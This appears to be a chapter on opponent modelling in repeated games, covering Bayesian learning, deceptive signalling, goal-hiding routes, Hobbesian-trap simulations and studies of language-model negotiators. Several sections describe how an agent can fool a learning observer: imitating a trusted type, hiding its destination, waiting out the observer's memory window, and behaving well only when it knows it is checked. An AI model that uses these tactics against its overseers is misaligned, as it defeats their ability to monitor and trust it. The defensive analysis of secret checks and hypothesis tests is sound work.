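Giving less weight to older actions is risky when the agent knows the observer does this. An opportunist that knows how far back the observer looks can wait until its last broken deal has dropped out of the record. Keeping a separate list of serious breaches would make this harder.

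### Steering an observer that learns

An agent can also mislead an observer about its payoffs. In the earlier inspection example, the partner is either wary, working well only under inspection, or proud, working well only when trusted. The observer inspects the first delivery to find out which. It then inspects every later delivery if the partner honoured the first, and none if the partner cheated.

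A wary partner that honours the first delivery gets 3 for it and 3 for each later one. If it cheats on the first delivery, it gets only 1, but the observer mistakes it for a proud partner and stops inspecting, so it can cheat for 5 on every later delivery. Compared with honouring the first delivery, it loses 2 once and gains 2 each time after that, so it is ahead from the third delivery onwards.

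The deception works only if the observer stops learning. If wary and proud partners choose by the softmax rule with η = 1, the first response multiplies the odds that the partner is proud by 7.4. But each time the partner cheats without an inspection, the odds are divided by 7.4, so after two such cheats the observer would think it is probably wary. To keep deceiving the observer, the partner would have to honour deliveries that nobody inspects. It would get 3 for each, the same as under inspection, so giving up 2 on the first delivery would gain it nothing.

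An agent can even imitate a type whose interests are completely opposed to the observer's. The best strategy against that type is maximin, which the observer could have worked out without studying the agent. The observer still gets its guaranteed payoff but gains nothing from learning.

Observers that minimise regret can be influenced in a similar way. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people who let learning programs play a repeated game for them. Each user tells their program what they want, and the program minimises regret on that basis. Users may do better by lying to their own program, because a false report can change how the other programs learn to respond.

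In one example, two firms sell the same product. The price is 1 minus the total quantity they produce, and both firms have a production cost of 1/2 per unit. The table shows what happens when the firms report this cost truthfully or understate it.

| Cost reported by firm 1 | Cost reported by firm 2 | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
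| 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

When firm 1 understates its cost, its program produces more than it should at the true cost. Firm 2's program learns to predict this and cuts its own output from 1/6 to 1/8, which more than makes up for firm 1's extra production. Firm 2's program responds correctly to the data it receives, yet its owner loses about 44 per cent of the profit.

Firm 2 has the same reason to misreport. In the equilibrium between the two users, both report a cost of 2/5 and earn less than if both had been honest. Neither can avoid this loss by being honest while the other misreports. Kolumbus and Nisan found that in other games, misreporting can leave both users better off. Their analysis covers games in which the programs' average play settles in a known way, so it doesn't apply to every market with learning programs.

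### Hiding a destination

Inverse planning assumes that an agent takes a fairly efficient route to its goal. An agent that knows this can choose a route that fits several goals.

Suppose an agent on a square grid is ten rows below two possible destinations. A is three columns to its left and B is three columns to its right, and the agent wants to reach B. The shortest routes to B take 13 steps. If the agent goes right first, an observer will soon guess B. To hide its destination for longer, the agent can walk straight up for ten steps and then turn right. This route also takes 13 steps, and during the first ten the observer has no reason to think B more likely than A.

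The agent can also mislead the observer by taking a step to the left first. This adds two steps to the journey, because it must come back. If the observer judges routes only by the number of wasted steps, with η = 1, two wasted steps make B less likely by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4. The observer would then be 88 per cent confident in A.

Neither trick works to the end, because the agent must eventually go to B. On the straight route, the last three steps reveal the destination. That is soon enough for a guard who can reach either destination in two steps, but a guard who needs five must decide while the odds are still even.

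An observer that expects deception can also learn from how well a route hides the agent's goal. There are 286 shortest routes to B, and only one goes straight up for the first ten steps. Suppose 99 per cent of agents pick one of these routes at random and 1 per cent take the straight route to hide their destination. Seeing an agent take the straight route would then raise the probability that it is hiding its destination from 1 to 74 per cent, but would not show whether it was going to A or B. This inference would be much weaker for people, who often prefer routes with few turns.

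### Striking before the other side grows stronger

An observer that cannot trust what it sees may decide to act before the agent becomes dangerous. *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) simulates this problem with two civilisations in space that cannot communicate. In a Hobbesian trap, each side may attack out of fear that the other will attack first.

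Each civilisation's technology grows over time. A civilisation can destroy a weaker one within its reach, and it can hide some of its technology. It loses 1 point if it is destroyed. Kuusela and Roy compared "selfish" civilisations, which lose nothing by attacking, with "weakly universalist" ones, which lose 0.1 points by attacking because they would rather not destroy others. They then asked what a strong civilisation would do if it thought a weaker one might overtake it.

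They also varied how each side models the other. A level-1 civilisation assumes the other acts at random. A level-2 civilisation predicts what the other will do by assuming the other is at level 1.

| Civilisation making the choice | What the stronger side does |
|---|---|
| Selfish, either level | Attacks whenever the other might overtake it |
| Universalist, level 1 | Attacks more often the surer it is that the other will overtake it |
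| Universalist, level 2, knows the other is universalist | Never attacks |
| Universalist, level 2, thinks the other is equally likely to be selfish | Attacks in up to about 23 per cent of runs |

Reasoning about the other side's reasoning stopped the attacks when both sides knew that attacking carried a penalty. A level-1 civilisation fears that its rival might attack at random, whereas a level-2 civilisation understands that a universalist rival would gain nothing by attacking a civilisation that had become too weak to threaten it. The attacks returned only when the stronger side was unsure what the weaker side wanted. The simulation doesn't show that deeper reasoning generally makes attacks more frequent.

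Uncertainty also changed the weaker side's behaviour. A level-2 weaker civilisation hid in no more than 8 per cent of runs when both sides knew that the other was universalist, but in 31 to 50 per cent when it was unsure. Hiding can protect a weak agent from attack, but it removes evidence that the stronger side could use to judge the threat.

The 23 per cent figure is imprecise, with a confidence interval of nearly 25 percentage points on either side. Kuusela and Roy also left out much that matters in conflicts between states. In their model, attacks are instantaneous and completely destroy a weaker target, so no survivors can retaliate. The civilisations know each other's locations, and no third party can respond. Kuusela and Roy acknowledge that even a simple message such as "I am not a threat" might change the results, although a selfish civilisation could send it too.

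### Evidence that stays informative

When an agent must behave well to be trusted, observers can benefit from that behaviour even if the agent later cheats. In the example with 20 observers, an opportunist honours the first 14 deals, which earns the observers a total of 28. It can cheat only once before they all know its type, and they lose 4 when it does. The observers therefore gain at least 24 from an opportunist, even though they don't learn its type until it cheats.

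This is a good reason to accept imitation in ordinary dealings, but only if the final loss is small enough. A loss of more than 28 from the one broken deal would outweigh the gains from all the honoured ones, and agents have the most reason to stop imitating when the stakes rise. The argument is also weaker when imitation requires little useful behaviour, as when an agent takes two extra steps to hide its destination, which doesn't benefit the observer.

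Before relying on an action as evidence, the observer can ask whether the agent might have chosen it to influence the observer. Antos and Pfeffer describe reasoning patterns that help with this. If the action affects the agent's payoff only directly, the observer can treat it as an ordinary trace. If it could also work through signalling, manipulation or control over information, the observer should allow for different types of agent acting the same way for different reasons. Traces the agent left before it knew anyone was interested are safer evidence, as are signals that would leave an agent worse off if it used them to misrepresent its type.

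An observer may also learn more from one deliberate breach than from a long clean record, provided it can tell a breach from an accident. In the chain-store game, for example, rivals learn nothing from an early fight because weak and strong chains would both fight, but if a chain gives way even once, they learn that it is weak.

Observers can also check behaviour without announcing it. Suppose an opportunist honours 90 per cent of the deliveries it knows the observer will check but only 50 per cent of the others, while a reliable partner honours 90 per cent of both. Five good results from announced checks don't change the odds that the partner is reliable, but five from secret checks multiply those odds by about 19. If the opportunist learns that there are secret checks but can't tell which deliveries they cover, it has to honour 90 per cent of all deliveries to match a reliable partner's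 record. The checks then no longer distinguish the two types, but the observer receives as many good deliveries from either.

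## When does modelling the other agent pay?

An observer that acts on a model of the agent can get better results than one that plays safe, but it risks more if the model is wrong. The choice depends partly on how likely the observer is to find an accurate model. Kalai and Lehrer proved that an observer's forecasts become accurate if its prior gives the agent's true strategy some positive probability. They didn't show how an observer would come to have such a prior, which is hard to construct when the agent is also modelling the observer.

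### Two players who model each other

In matching pennies, two players each show a coin as heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the other player if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose each player believes that the other shows heads with some fixed probability, and considers every probability possible. Given that belief, each player's best response is to count the other's past choices and respond to the more frequent one. But then each player's choices depend on what the other has played, so neither shows heads with a fixed probability, and each uses a strategy that the other had ruled out.

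A broader prior doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each player thinks that the other's choices depend on at most the last ten rounds. To learn which of these strategies the other is using, a player needs a record of the whole match, so its own choices depend on more than the last ten rounds. Again, neither player's prior includes the other's actual strategy.

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that in many infinitely repeated games, if both players have sufficiently diverse beliefs and choose best responses to them, each picks a strategy that the other was certain it would not play.

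The working version of the paper, Nachbar (1996), explains the idea of the proof. For any plan the matcher follows that doesn't involve chance, the other player has a counter-plan that shows the opposite side of the coin every time, so the matcher loses 1 in every round. The matcher could have averaged 0 by tossing its coin. If the plan is still the matcher's best response given its prior, the matcher must be so sure the other player won't use the counter-plan that it could not learn to predict it, even while losing to it. But the counter-plan is only the matcher's plan with heads and tails swapped, so a prior broad enough to cover the plan for one player should cover the counter-plan for the other.

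Choosing at random doesn't avoid the conflict. If a randomised plan is a best response, so is every deterministic plan it might select, and the argument applies to each of those.

Nachbar counts a set of strategies as broad if it is neutral, meaning that it does not depend on the payoffs, treats both players alike and includes trivial variations of its members. In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, no beliefs let both players learn to predict every strategy in such a set and also find a best response within it. This also holds for other games where neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, provided the players are impatient enough. The dealing game is not one of these, because in a single round cheating is never worse for the partner than honouring, whatever the observer does. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) later extended the result to a more general diversity condition.

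A single observer also has no method of modelling that succeeds against every possible agent, because a partner that knows the observer's forecasting rule can do the opposite of what the rule predicts. Such a partner cheats whenever the rule puts the chance of honouring above 1/2, and honours otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 1/2, and an observer that deals whenever its forecast is above 2/3 loses 4 each time it deals.

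Nachbar claims only that broad priors can't guarantee success, not that players usually fail to predict each other. Two players who start in equilibrium already predict each other correctly, though they didn't learn to by playing. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, found another exception. Players need to be able to learn only the strategies that would be optimal to play, rather than every strategy in the set. This weaker requirement can be met in an important class of games that includes coordination games. For example, two people trying to meet in New York have no reason to follow a counter-plan that keeps them apart.

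The observer may also face an agent that isn't modelling anyone, such as the supplier that ships only to customers who complain. Its strategy doesn't change while the observer learns it.

### When nobody has a reason to randomise

Dean Foster and Peyton Young's *Impossibility of predicting* describes very simple games in which rational players who are unsure of each other's payoffs almost never learn to predict each other or come close to playing an equilibrium.

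A version of matching pennies shows how this can happen. Suppose chance adds a small amount to each payoff before play starts, each player learns only its own payoffs and, for simplicity, both care only about the current round. A player that always maximises its payoff is willing to toss its coin only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it. With randomly altered payoffs, this almost never happens, so both players make a definite choice in every round. If both could predict well, each would be nearly certain of the other's next coin. But then the player about to lose would switch, so at least one of them must be predicting badly.

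The argument fails if players make small mistakes. A matcher that gives its opponent a 51 per cent chance of showing heads expects a payoff of 0.02 from heads and −0.02 from tails. If it always took the better option, it would show heads every time. Under the softmax rule with η = 1, it shows heads only 51 per cent of the time. Two such players can settle into showing heads and tails almost equally often and forecast each other accurately.

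However, they gain almost nothing from their forecasts. A player that knows its opponent shows heads 51 per cent of the time can gain only 0.02 a round. An accurate model is more useful when the agent's behaviour is further from equilibrium, as when an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time.

### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

Bayes' rule compares the observer's hypotheses only with one another, so their probabilities add up to 1 even if all of them are wrong. Suppose the observer considers two types of partner, a reliable one that honours 90 per cent of deals and an opportunist that honours 50 per cent. The partner actually alternates between honouring and cheating. After ten deals, the observer is 99 per cent sure that the partner is an opportunist and stops dealing, although it could have dealt safely every second time.

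Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, developed a test of whether a single hypothesis is correct, without comparing it with alternatives. In each round, the observer notes what the agent did and uses the hypothesis to simulate what it might have done in the same situation. It gives both sequences a score for how well they fit the hypothesis, and averages the differences:

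T = average over rounds t of [score of actual actions up to t − score of simulated actions up to t]

The observer then needs to know how large a difference chance alone would produce. It simulates many more sequences from the hypothesis, calculates T for each, and fits a curve to the results. The p-value is approximately the curve's height at the actual T divided by its peak height. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy rejected the hypothesis in their experiments when the p-value was below 0.01.

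One of their scores is the probability of the agent's action under the hypothesis, divided by the probability of the most likely action. Under the reliable type, an honoured deal scores 1 and a broken one scores 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A reliable partner averages 0.91, while one that honours half its deals averages 0.56. A partner that honours every deal averages 1, and the test can eventually detect that this differs from the expected 0.91 too.

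The choice of score determines which errors the test can find. If the hypothesis is that the partner honours half its deals at random, every action has the same probability and scores 1, so this score can't detect a partner that alternates between honouring and breaking deals. A score that takes account of order could detect it, because random choices would alternate perfectly over ten deals only once in 512 times. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's method can combine several scores, which may reveal errors that a single score would miss.

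They tried the test on 1,000 simulated interactions, each lasting 10,000 rounds. The agents chose their actions with changing random probabilities and did not respond to anyone. The hypothesis was right in half of the interactions. With most combinations of scores, the test gave the correct answer in nearly every round, whether the agents had 2, 10 or 20 actions. A score that used only the overall frequency of each action was very bad at detecting wrong hypotheses, because in the long run all these agents used each of their actions about equally often.

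The test was less reliable with agents that responded to the other player. It usually accepted a correct hypothesis but often failed to reject a wrong one. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy explain that the test relies on passive observation, so it can't separate strategies that differ only in their response to actions the observer never takes. Accuracy improved when the observer acted at random and so saw more of the agent's responses. Accuracy remained fairly low for agents controlled by neural networks, partly because two different networks can behave almost identically.

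If the observer keeps rejecting a hypothesis, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest that it either construct a new one or adopt a default such as maximin. The record of past deals may help it choose. If a partner has alternated for ten deals, the obvious new hypothesis is that it will keep alternating, and the observer can check this against the next few deals. The first ten don't count as a test, because the observer chose the hypothesis to fit them. If the record shows no pattern, the observer can decline to deal, ask for a deposit, or use a restricted Nash response that places less trust in its model than before.

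A rejected hypothesis may still be good enough to act on. With thousands of deals, the test would reject a forecast that the partner honours 90 per cent of them if the true rate were 85 per cent. Both figures are above 2/3, so the observer would make the same decision with either. Conversely, a hypothesis that has passed every test on ordinary deals may be badly wrong about a large one.

### An experiment with foraging agents

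An observer with an accurate model can still gain little from it. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) compared two learning programs, only one of which explicitly modelled its opponent, to find out when a model helps. Each program raced an opponent to collect food on an 11-by-11 grid. It could see either two or five cells around it, but not through walls. The maps gave neither side an advantage, so two equally good players would each collect half the food, a share Petran and Edelkamp call the value of the game.

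The opponent model is a neural network that uses the opponent's movements to estimate the probability that it is heading for each cell. After each practice game, the program trains the network to predict, from earlier observations, where the opponent next found food. The playing network receives the probabilities as a map, alongside its view of the grid. The baseline has a similar playing network but no map.

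On a map with seven pieces of food scattered behind walls, the program with the model recovered 95 per cent of the game's value when it could see two cells, and 99.9 per cent when it could see five. The baseline recovered 77 to 88 per cent. These figures are for the opponent both programs had trained against and a training method that looks three moves ahead when updating an action's value.

Petran and Edelkamp also tested both programs against two other opponents. In the table, the greedy forager is the training opponent, which heads for the nearest food but gives way if it believes the learner is closer. The committed forager picks a piece of food at random and sticks with it. The tracker sees the whole map and tries to reach the food nearest the learner before the learner does. The last column shows the results with the model's output replaced by zeros during play.

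| Opponent | Cells visible | Lead over the baseline, in pieces of food | Lead with the output blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy forager | 2 | 0.64 | −0.47 |
| Greedy forager | 5 | 0.41 | −0.07 |
| Committed forager | 2 | 0.31 | −0.37 |
| Committed forager | 5 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Tracker | 2 | 0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | 5 | 0.02 | −0.10 |

The advantage also held against the committed forager, which neither playing program had encountered before. But the opponent model's initial training had included such foragers, so this doesn't show that it could predict a new kind of opponent. Each setting also had only three training runs. With two cells visible, the advantage against the committed forager varied between runs by about as much as the average advantage.

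The lead almost disappeared against the tracker. The tracker's destination depends on the learner's own position and plans, which the learner already knows, whereas a forager's depends on the food, and the learner often can't see where the forager is going.

In five of the six rows, the program did worse than the baseline when its predictions were blanked. The program was clearly using its predictions, but the size of the drop overstates how much they helped, because the program had learned to rely on a map that was suddenly empty and the baseline had learned to play without one.

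The model also helped when the programs used a less effective training method, which looks only one move ahead. With five cells visible on the scattered map, all three baseline runs finished with less than half of the game's value. The program with the model never failed this way. Its lead over the baseline against the greedy forager was 1.50 pieces, and 0.84 of this remained after blanking. It also kept a clear lead against the tracker. So the model had helped the program learn to play, apart from any help it gave during the game. Petran and Edelkamp could not tell whether this came from inferring the opponent's goals or from the extra information about the past the model provided.

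On another map, where five pieces of food lay close together, both programs recovered nearly all of the game's value under the better training method. A player that loses the race to one piece can go for another nearby, so it gains little from knowing where its opponent is going.

A simpler aid can sometimes replace the model. On the scattered map, Petran and Edelkamp gave both programs a running estimate of where the food and the opponent were. With five cells visible, the modelling program's lead fell from 0.96 pieces to 0.04, averaged over both training methods. With two cells visible, it fell only from 0.90 to 0.60, so inferring the opponent's destination was still useful.

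The baseline had also adapted to the greedy forager during training, but without separately predicting the forager's destination. The experiment therefore measures what an explicit model adds to a program that already learns from experience, rather than comparing modelling with safe play. The poker experiments by Johanson and colleagues are closer to that comparison. In them, a best response won heavily from the modelled opponent but lost to others.

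### Language models in repeated negotiations

Large language models can describe an opponent's likely plans in words, and *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether doing so helps them negotiate. In one game, a seller with a production cost of 43 bargains with a buyer who can pay up to 63, and neither knows the other's limit. In another, two agents trade resources that they value differently.

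Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash played the first game 20 times, and each could read the record of all their earlier negotiations. In most cases, the agent did no better in the last five games than in the first five, so having the record was not enough for it to learn how to respond.

Liu and colleagues therefore built a method based on fictitious play. Before each move, the agent proposes five strategies and writes a message for each. Another language model reads the record and imitates the opponent, so the agent can simulate the rest of the negotiation after each message. The agent then sends the message with the best simulated result. Liu and colleagues prove that, for a given error per turn in the imitation, the resulting loss grows at most linearly with the number of turns the opponent takes. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the opponent has five turns and the predicted probabilities are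 off by at most 0.02 each time, an agent that plans optimally against the imitation loses at most 0.10.

They tested the method with Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, in two roles in each game. It had the highest average payoff in 11 of the 12 comparisons, though some of its leads were far smaller than the uncertainty. The alternatives included choosing among five messages without simulating the opponent, and telling the agent to carry out the whole simulation in a single reply. The single reply, in which the agent described what the opponent might do, did worse in those 11 comparisons than having another model act out the opponent.

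More thinking before each move lowered the average payoff in four of the eight comparisons with models that have a thinking mode, and produced large gains in three of the other four. Three of the four falls were smaller than the uncertainty, and the fourth was only somewhat larger. These results support Liu and colleagues' claim that longer reasoning is not sufficient, but they are weak evidence that it does harm.

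*SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-4o a more explicit model of its opponent. After each round, GPT-4o suggests beliefs or intermediate steps that might have led from what the opponent saw to what it did. The program builds these into a diagram, keeps the steps that recur most often, and follows the arrows to predict the next action. It also retrieves past examples of reasoning that led to correct predictions.

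Cao and colleagues tested their method in a guessing game in which the target is 80 per cent of the average guess. Averaged over several kinds of opponent, the method won 53 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for an agent that used level-k reasoning and 35 per cent for one that wrote out its reasoning step by step. The table shows how the results changed as they added parts of the method.

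| Version of the agent | Prediction error | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 43.0% | 0.04 |
| With a simple diagram from observations to actions | 30.4% | 0.19 |
| With intermediate steps added | 27.1% | 0.51 |
| With rarely used steps removed | 26.9% | 0.54 |
| With examples of successful reasoning | 25.3% | 0.61 |

Better predictions went with more wins, but the two did not improve proportionally. Adding intermediate reasoning steps reduced the prediction error by only about three percentage points, yet the win rate rose from 0.19 to 0.51. Because the closest guess wins, a small improvement in prediction can change the outcome of a game. The added reasoning may also have helped the agent choose its own number, separately from improving its forecast.

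Cao and colleagues then gave GPT-4o's model of the opponent to a much weaker program, Llama 3 8B. Llama's win rate against the same opponent rose from 0.07 to 0.31. This shows that one agent can use another's model of an opponent, at least when the opponent stays the same.

### Do the beliefs themselves improve payoffs?

A program that forms beliefs about its opponent may get a higher payoff than one that doesn't because of other differences between the two. *EpiAgent* (2026) addresses this by changing the beliefs of a trained program. The program, based on the small language model Qwen2.5-3B, plays a bargaining game and a simple form of poker. Each opponent has a hidden style of play, one of three in bargaining and one of four in poker. The program guesses the style and then chooses an action. It learns to guess by checking how well its guess predicts the opponent's next action, without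 being told the true style.

The table shows its average payoff against one opponent when it used a random guess, its own guess or the true style.

| Game and role | Random guess | Own guess | True style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, agent 0 | 0.009 | 0.160 | 0.197 |
| Bargaining, agent 1 | 0.406 | 0.429 | 0.506 |
| Poker, agent 0 | 0.049 | 0.181 | 0.232 |
| Poker, agent 1 | 0.091 | 0.172 | 0.195 |

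In three of the four rows, the program achieved more than 70 per cent of the gain from knowing the true style by using its own guesses. In the fourth, where it played agent 1 in bargaining, it achieved only 23 per cent. The comparison with random guessing probably exaggerates the value of having a belief at all, because a random guess is wrong at least two-thirds of the time and may lead the program to a worse action than it would choose with no guess.

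The experiments also compared the program with one that had similar training but did not state beliefs about its opponent. For games without illegal moves, *EpiAgent* reports average payoffs as agent 0 of 0.092 with beliefs and 0.041 without them in bargaining, and 0.042 and −0.026 in poker. Excluding games with illegal moves matters because the programs that relied on prompts alone broke the rules in 23 to 55 per cent of poker games. Each violation carried a 3-point penalty, so their low overall scores are a poor measure of how well they understood their opponents.

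The models in these studies are all older than the leading models of October 2026, and several are much smaller. The results show that adding a separate opponent model could improve their play, but stronger models may need this help less or benefit from it in different situations.

### When the stated reasoning misreads the opponent

Language models often discuss their opponents without any special method. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between language models and well-known strategies such as tit for tat. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. They explained almost 32,000 of their moves, often mentioning how long the game might last and what strategy the opponent seemed to be using.

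Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that this reasoning contributed to the models' decisions. But the models were told to explain every move before making it, and no group played without giving explanations, so the tournaments can't show whether explaining a move led to higher payoffs.

One of their examples shows how the reasoning could go wrong. A Gemini model was playing against generous tit for tat, which forgives one defection in ten. After three rounds, Gemini noted that its opponent had defected twice and cooperated once, concluded that it would probably defect again, and defected. But generous tit for tat defects only after the other player has defected, so Gemini must have defected in the first two rounds and then treated the retaliation as a fixed tendency.

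The mistake considerably lowered Gemini's expected score. The match had a 25 per cent chance of ending after each round, so an average of three more rounds would follow the current one. Under the tournament's payoffs, cooperating from then on would have scored about 9 points on average, even if the opponent was about to retaliate once more. Defecting every time would have scored about 5.6. Gemini had made the same error as an observer that uses fictitious play against an opponent that responds to the observer's moves.
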